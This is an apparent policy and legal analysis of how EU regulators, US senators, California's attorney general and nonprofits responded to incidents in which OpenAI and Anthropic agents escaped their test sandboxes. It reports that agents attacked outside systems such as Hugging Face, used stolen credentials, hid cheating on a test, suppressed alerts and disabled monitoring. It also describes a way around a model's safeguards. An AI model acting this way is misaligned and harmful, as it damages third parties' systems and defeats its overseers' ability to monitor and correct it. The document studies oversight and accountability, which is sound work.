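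The companies could also have a defence based on the dates of the incidents. Article 101 did not apply until 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July. EU law generally bars a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for how it ran its tests in July. The argument would not help a company whose failings continued into August, or one that misled the Commission in a later reply.

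The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. If the defence about dates fails, the Commission could in principle fine OpenAI as late as July 2036 for conduct in July 2026.

### July and August: private notice and general requests

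An official confirmed at a briefing on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. Members of the European Parliament had no notice of the Hugging Face attack before the announcement. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

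At the July briefing, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. The Commission could not yet compel developers to show that they had such tools, because its enforcement powers began two days later.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to fill this gap by acting on qualified alerts from the Scientific Panel starting in August 2025, a year before its full powers took effect. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year. OpenAI's agents had begun posting on the German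 wiki in May, before the appointment, and they attacked Hugging Face about six weeks after it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two sets of questions, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

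Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring of how models are used. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. All three subjects resemble problems at OpenAI that summer, when its agents escaped their sandbox, its staff did not act on early warnings, and critics questioned its terms for the outside review.

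However, the August requests were general supervisory requests sent to dozens of companies, most of which had no known incident. OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received them. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said it had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). KIberblick also found that the requests went mainly to companies outside such talks. The Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it plausibly left them out.

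### September: the warning about recall

On 11 September, researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems in May. At the Commission's daily press briefing that day, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

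According to KIberblick, the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier was describing powers already in the Act, and he did not announce that the Commission was preparing to use them. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, though a restriction or recall would depend on that.

By then, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests were not an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but it has no power to enforce the Act against model providers. Anthropic had voluntarily offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model.

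### October to December: questions about the incidents

On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. According to the European Commission, the panel also discussed the prospect of AI systems improving themselves and whether people can still monitor advanced models. Neither the panel nor the Commission has announced a qualified alert about the incidents.

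Five days later, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and sent requests for information, but she did not name any company. The same day, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. The Office had sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

Unlike the August requests, these concerned specific incidents. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could help the Commission in the dispute over internal models, since one official has said that the Act becomes enforceable when an escaped model affects the EU market.

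The requests also brought the Commission closer to evaluating the models. Until October, the Office had only documents that the companies had provided voluntarily, and these could not satisfy Article 92's condition for an evaluation. If the Office also finds the formal replies insufficient, it can demand access to the models to check compliance.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on the record that it had not yet opened a proceeding, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies.

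The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. A case on those grounds would have an advantage over one about late reporting, because both companies had contacted the Commission before going public. But the Commission would have to show that the duty to assess risks already applied while the models were being tested, which the companies' lawyers would almost certainly dispute.

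### Staff and expertise

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen, in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament, put the AI Office's total staff at more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The two figures for the unit may differ because of when or how each source counted.

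On either count, the unit is small for its task. The August requests alone went to almost as many companies as the unit has staff, although other teams would handle the questions about copyright. The unit must monitor risks from biological attacks, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control. This year's amendments to the AI Act also made the Office responsible for some AI systems as well as the models they are built on.

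Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission on 18 May that the Office had too few resources for the scale and complexity of its work. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the current size of the safety unit.

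Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office can now demand access, but it still needs people who can evaluate the models. In July the European Commission announced plans for a new EU capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, and it expects this to be running in 2027. Until then, an evaluation of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would depend heavily on ENISA, the Scientific Panel and contractors. The Commission can save time by appointing panel members directly, without a public call for candidates.

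### Is the AI Office moving quickly?

The closest comparison is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for online platforms. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms, whose duties began in August 2023. It opened its first formal case, against X, that December and fined the company €120 million two years later. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million (Eunews, 2026).

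If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, it will have taken four or five months from when its powers began, about as long as it took with X. That would be quick for the AI Office, since Christoph points out that the DSA team was larger and had years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office also had procedural rules ready and sent requests to more than 30 companies in its first month of enforcement. Mätzler, whose clients have to answer these requests, thinks they were more demanding than their title suggested.

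The Commission looks slower if the comparison starts in August 2025, when model providers first had to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. A case in December 2026 would come 16 months after that. Legislators chose to delay enforcement by a year, but the Commission was responsible for appointing the Scientific Panel and took ten months of that year to do it.

The DSA cases also suggest that fines will come too late to affect the models involved. If the Commission took as long as it did in the X case, it would fine OpenAI around the end of 2028, when GPT-5.6 Sol will probably be obsolete. A binding commitment on how OpenAI tests its models could take effect much sooner and would also cover later models.

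Critics want the Office to act before harm occurs. In July, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter urging it to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. In May, Christoph warned that enforcement might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but provides no useful safety information. Four months into enforcement, the known record gives some support to this concern. The Commission has asked many companies for information, but it has not announced an evaluation, a binding commitment or a measure against any of them.

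A company's written answers are limited evidence. In July, OpenAI could have given the Commission its mistaken explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and done so in good faith. The AI Office would not have had the transcripts that later led METR to a different conclusion.

Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance, so it can ask for original records as well as polished summaries. These records could include the agents' transcripts, the alerts that OpenAI's staff received in May and June, and the messages in which they decided to let the tests continue. The Commission has not published its October questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked for these records.

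## How Congress, California and private plaintiffs have responded

No single US body can question a model developer, test its models and fine it, as the European Commission can. After the Hugging Face incident, a Senate subcommittee, California's attorney general and a nonprofit law group each pursued OpenAI, and all three took their first formal steps in September 2026. The Senate can demand documents and testimony but cannot order a company to change its tests. A judge can order those changes only if the attorney general or the law group wins its case.

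### The senators' letters

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that covers disaster management. In a letter dated 9 September, he gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until 1 October to answer 16 questions, as Solender and Curi reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its August report.

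*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley wanted OpenAI's internal communications, technical information and its leaders' reasons for their decisions. The review by METR and Redwood Research largely did not cover these subjects, and Hawley criticised OpenAI for giving the reviewers too little information. He also asked Altman who is held liable when AI "goes rogue".

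Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately demanded that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to judge the risks of its models, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI told both senators that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, the same one Hawley considered incomplete.

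A senator's letter has no legal force. If a company ignores it, the committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. If the company refuses to comply, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, or it can refer the refusal to prosecutors as contempt of Congress. Either step requires a Senate vote and can take months. If a company does answer, knowingly making false statements to a congressional investigation can be a crime.

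It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the 16 questions by the deadline, or whether the subcommittee has issued a subpoena.

### The Senate hearing

The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before Hawley's deadline. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Responding to a congressional invitation or letter is voluntary.

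In Altman's absence, the senators relied on outsiders. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, of which roughly 700, or about 7%, attacked Hugging Face. He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test, and he described the attack as an "offshoot" of that larger effort. None of the witnesses Liu quoted, including Painter, could give an insider's account of why the tests had continued.

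Hawley favoured a liability rule of "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing law might already cover some incidents, through state claims for negligence and defective products and through federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected the case law to be confusing and preferred a new statute.

Existing legal claims only partly fit the Hugging Face incident. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the ignored warnings would help prove this. However, American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and much of Hugging Face's loss may have been financial. Product liability generally covers products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI never sold the prototype that led the attack, so this claim would face much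 the same problem as the EU's AI Act.

Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He proposed it for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. Hawley's rule would cover it, but would also make developers pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Supporters of strict liability see this as an advantage, because only the developer can decide whether to run the test.

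Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never disclose many incidents, so policymakers would not know how many had occurred. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate without controls, given how heavily it restricts the internet. The disagreement crossed party lines, and it matters because legislation is the Senate's main way to change what developers do.

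### California's investigation

State attorneys general began asking questions before the Senate did. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking information about the breach.

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. State authorities had told OpenAI that they had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, and Bonta was building a unit of AI specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

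Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. Unlike Hawley's letter, the subpoena is binding, and the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance. Bonta sued 47 days after serving it. In his complaint, he says he had by then received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and he accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

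During the investigation, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, Xinhua reported. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A "loss of control" could be anything from a blocked attempt to reach the internet to an attack lasting several days, and the public had no way to know whether most of the incidents were minor.

### What California alleges

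The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later. The caption cites two laws that were not written for AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance.

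Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents were "rogue". He says OpenAI knew that its models could hack and deceive, removed their protections for testing, and then ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

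Bonta's deception claim alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own internal policies. To win on this claim, he must identify particular statements and show that they were likely to mislead people. General assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are hard to prove false, but a specific statement that a test environment had no internet access would be much easier to disprove.

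The complaint covers other incidents, including attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information. Boone reported that Bonta cites two of OpenAI's later publications. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

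These later events matter to the nuisance claim because a court can order a defendant to end a nuisance only if it is continuing. The attack on Hugging Face was over by mid-July, so Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing is still dangerous. OpenAI can reply that it has since isolated its tests better, tightened internet access and added monitoring, as its August report described. The judge may have to decide how well those changes work, which would require technical evidence that the public has not seen.

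Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, however, its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July, before Hugging Face confirmed the break-in. This small discrepancy matters for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring failed completely or worked about a week late.

### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

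Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge instead counted each misleading message that OpenAI sent to customers, it could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of individual pieces of misleading marketing for pelvic implants.

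Restitution suits the deception claim better than a claim over the attack, because it returns money that a defendant obtained from its victims, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. Customers who paid for OpenAI's products because they believed its safety claims would have a better argument, but they would have to show that those claims led them to pay.

OpenAI has so far responded in public statements. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that since July it had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. Defendants in California usually have 30 days after receiving a complaint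 to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

This reply does not address the gap between 27 public disclosures and more than 80 known incidents. But it raises a fair concern about incentives. Bonta's case builds on facts that the company volunteered, so other developers may decide to publish less. Bonta would presumably answer that a company should not get credit for openness while withholding most of its incidents from investigators.

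### Why California could sue without a reportable incident

California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Their conclusion does not prevent a lawsuit, because the duty to report an incident is separate from liability for causing it.

The Unfair Competition Law is deliberately broad. The state does not have to prove that anyone died, that damage reached a billion dollars or that a model deceived its developer. Under the "fraudulent" part of the law, the state must show that members of the public were likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead them. The "unlawful" part lets a plaintiff treat violations of other statutes as unfair competition.

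The older Unfair Competition Law also offers a more useful remedy than SB 53, because it lets a judge order the company to change its conduct. SB 53's enforcement section provides for civil penalties.

However, a broad law gives a developer little guidance in advance. SB 53 specifies what a large developer must publish and when it must report, but the Unfair Competition Law does not specify how isolated a sandbox must be, so the judge would be setting a testing standard after the event. OpenAI could argue that California's legislature considered how to regulate frontier models, chose a light approach, and did not leave it to the courts to add stricter rules. That argument would be stronger against the claim that OpenAI's testing was unfair than against the claim that it misled people, since SB 53 does not permit companies to deceive the public.

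### The Midas Project's allegations under SB 53

A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking a different part of SB 53, the duty of large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of these four categories.

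The Midas Project, a nonprofit, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The models were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules.

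OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explains how the company's practices align with regulation. Under the Preparedness Framework, it rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

The defence is plausible for cyber risk, because OpenAI assessed that risk and published the result under a different label. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that category. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack in July, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 without a loss-of-control tier.

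If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Only Bonta, not the Midas Project, could sue for it. Such a case would be narrower than the one he filed but easier to prove, because he would need to compare OpenAI's framework with its published assessments rather than reconstruct what hundreds of agents and their supervisors did.

### The private lawsuit over the attack

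Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, the day before California's subpoena. Its complaint relies on the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, section 502 of California's Penal Code. The act makes unauthorised computer access a crime and lets victims sue.

LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone else to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

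The group wants no damages. It wants an injunction that bars OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission.

LASST first has to show that it is entitled to sue. Section 502 gives that right to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, which makes Hugging Face the natural plaintiff. An outside group would normally have to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, citing the breach of section 502 as the "unlawful" practice. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit. LASST may be able to argue that the attack forced it to divert staff time in this way.

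### Knowledge and intent when no person chose the attack

The main federal computer-access law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, and California's requires "knowing" access. Such laws assume a person who knows whose system they are entering, but nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. Ohm told senators that autonomous systems raise difficult questions under criminal statutes that depend on proof of human intent.

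Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, supports LASST's case by barring a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST argues "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

The section gives LASST only limited help. It removes a defence, but a plaintiff must still prove every part of its claim, including knowledge, and OpenAI can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. The section applies to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST must again show an injury of its own.

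The outcome may depend on whose knowledge the court counts. If the court requires that an OpenAI employee knew the agents were entering Hugging Face, the claim probably fails. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after it happened, and no public evidence suggests that anyone there knew earlier.

LASST's better argument rests on what OpenAI's employees already knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control before the attack. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, after its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. If a company keeps running agents that it knows will break into something, a court could find that it knowingly caused the access, even if it did not know who the victim would be. But the record so far does not clearly show that staff knew agents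 would attack outsiders, only that they knew agents had broken OpenAI's own rules.

A court might instead attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, just as the law often holds a company responsible for what its employees learn and do at work. The agents used stolen credentials and tried to hide what they had done, which would be strong evidence of knowledge in a person. But extending the rule to software would be a large step. It would also make a developer's legal position depend on its models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached a decision.

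Bonta's lawsuit largely avoids this problem. He can win the deception claim by showing what OpenAI told the public, and the nuisance claim by showing that the company's tests endanger others. Neither claim requires him to prove that a person or an AI model knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Why OpenAI has drawn more attention than Anthropic

Hawley's letter, California's lawsuit and LASST's September suit were all about OpenAI. Hawley mentioned Anthropic to cite its researchers' warnings about the danger. Three of them had said publicly that week that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

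On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Lawyers from LASST and from Gerstein Harrow, the firm that worked on the September suit, also represent these plaintiffs.

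Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the filing in that case, lists further incidents involving both companies. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and accessed an Australian government healthcare database. According to news reports cited in the filing, Anthropic's models gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and accessed Georgia's paywalled vote-count data.

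OpenAI's case probably drew more attention than Anthropic's for several reasons. Hugging Face is well known and announced the attack itself, whereas Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered. OpenAI's case also involved far more agents, and its staff had missed warnings for weeks. Anthropic found and disclosed its first incidents itself, and could attribute them largely to a misunderstanding.

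The harm alone would not justify the difference, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies. One of Anthropic's cases may even be harder to defend on the question of knowledge, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and carried on. If a court ever treated a model's knowledge as its developer's, what the model wrote would be strong evidence against Anthropic.

OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out therefore has some merit, but is unlikely to help the company much in court. A prosecutor or attorney general can generally choose to sue one company first, and a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that a competitor did something similar.

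The November suit will be harder to win than either case against OpenAI, because its plaintiffs want to prevent future catastrophes as well as respond to past intrusions, and the order they seek would affect five companies' entire research programmes. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted whether anyone could sue to stop such a risk before a disaster happened. A judge willing to order safer sandboxes may still think legislators should decide whether to impose a general halt.

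### The three routes compared

| | Senate inquiry | California's case | LASST's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal step, counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | Letter after 50 days | Subpoena after 71 days; lawsuit after 118 | Lawsuit after 70 days |
| Access to evidence | Voluntary answers unless the subcommittee issues a subpoena | Investigative subpoena, then documents and sworn testimony in the lawsuit | Documents and sworn testimony in the lawsuit |
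| Publicity | Open hearing and published letter | Public complaint; a judge may keep some evidence confidential | Same as California's case |
| Power to change conduct | None directly; Congress can pass a law | Injunction, order to end a nuisance, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Injunction |

The Senate acted fastest, and its hearing presented METR's findings to a national audience within three weeks of Hawley's letter. But the hearing revealed little about OpenAI's decisions because the company's chief executive did not attend. California's subpoena produced a more important fact, the count of more than 80 incidents, although Bonta considers OpenAI's response grossly inadequate.

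Bonta's lawsuit gave him a stronger way to obtain the rest. Both sides in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. Bonta could ask for the alerts from May and June and question the people who let the tests continue. LASST can seek the same evidence, but OpenAI may persuade the judge to dismiss LASST's case early.

A full trial could take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the models involved. A judge can act earlier by granting a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. California sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 over the status of their drivers and won a preliminary injunction that August, although the companies' appeal delayed its effect. OpenAI could also settle, as many companies do when an attorney general sues, and accept binding rules on testing, with an outside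 monitor to check compliance. Such a settlement would resemble the commitments that the European Commission can make binding under the AI Act.

LASST's proposed injunction would largely require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it. If agents escaped again, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI had wilfully disobeyed the order, which would raise the problem of intent again. A judge could more easily enforce an order to isolate test networks, monitor agents continuously and stop a test after any unauthorised access, because the judge could check whether OpenAI had taken each step without deciding what an agent knew.

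## What the US federal government can do about a frontier model

No federal law deals specifically with break-ins by AI models. The federal government's strongest tools apply to a model's release. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer worldwide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, in which companies need the government's approval in practice although no law requires it. It gives officials much less control over companies' internal tests, where that year's intrusions began.

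### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process behind the order began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

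The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can work out whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU and California, but under the order it has to ask the government whether a model is covered.

The executive order's framework lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

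The White House had finished the framework by 4 August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It did not publish the framework, and the order does not require it to (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner wrote. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a developer promises by joining, or whether the framework mentions incidents.

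The order does not require anyone to report such incidents. Its 30-day period runs back from a planned release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have volunteered the prototype as a model "under development", but the order would not have required the company to isolate its tests or to tell anyone that agents had escaped. The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which collects reports of flaws that need fixing, not accounts of who exploited them.

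One section directs the US attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by employing AI agents. This wording fits a criminal who sets agents on a target. If a developer's agents escaped by accident, a prosecutor who charged the developer would face the same problem of intent as the nonprofit LASST does in its California suit.

### Testing by CAISI

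The Commerce Department's CAISI leads the government's unclassified tests of frontier models, while the NSA decides on classified thresholds under the order. CAISI cannot force developers to take part. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). By then, Anthropic had worked with the government on such testing for nearly two years.

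CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model's ability to break into other systems fits that description well. The security of a company's own test environment is a different subject, and CAISI's published list of tasks does not include investigating incidents.

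After an intrusion, then, CAISI could examine the model only if the developer agreed, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access.

CAISI's resources and independence are also in doubt. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to establish it in statute, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently become involved in CAISI's work, with officials there asked to report informally to a White House office. That could speed up decisions, but it would also give developers more reason to suspect that politics had influenced a technical finding.

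### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

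The government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. It argued that a standard this strict would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

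The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as the flaw. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites another official's statement that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. On this account, the administration turned to export controls after an informal request failed.

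The Commerce Department first relaxed the controls on 26 June, when it allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The company said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, but if CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the case for withdrawing the models looks weaker.

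Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, promptly report significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, and supply computing power for government tests. These commitments mainly concern what other people might do with Claude. They do not expressly cover a model that breaks into someone's systems during Anthropic's own tests. Such a break-in had already happened without the company's knowledge.

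### The legal basis and its limits

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers linked to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had never before applied one to every foreign person in the world.

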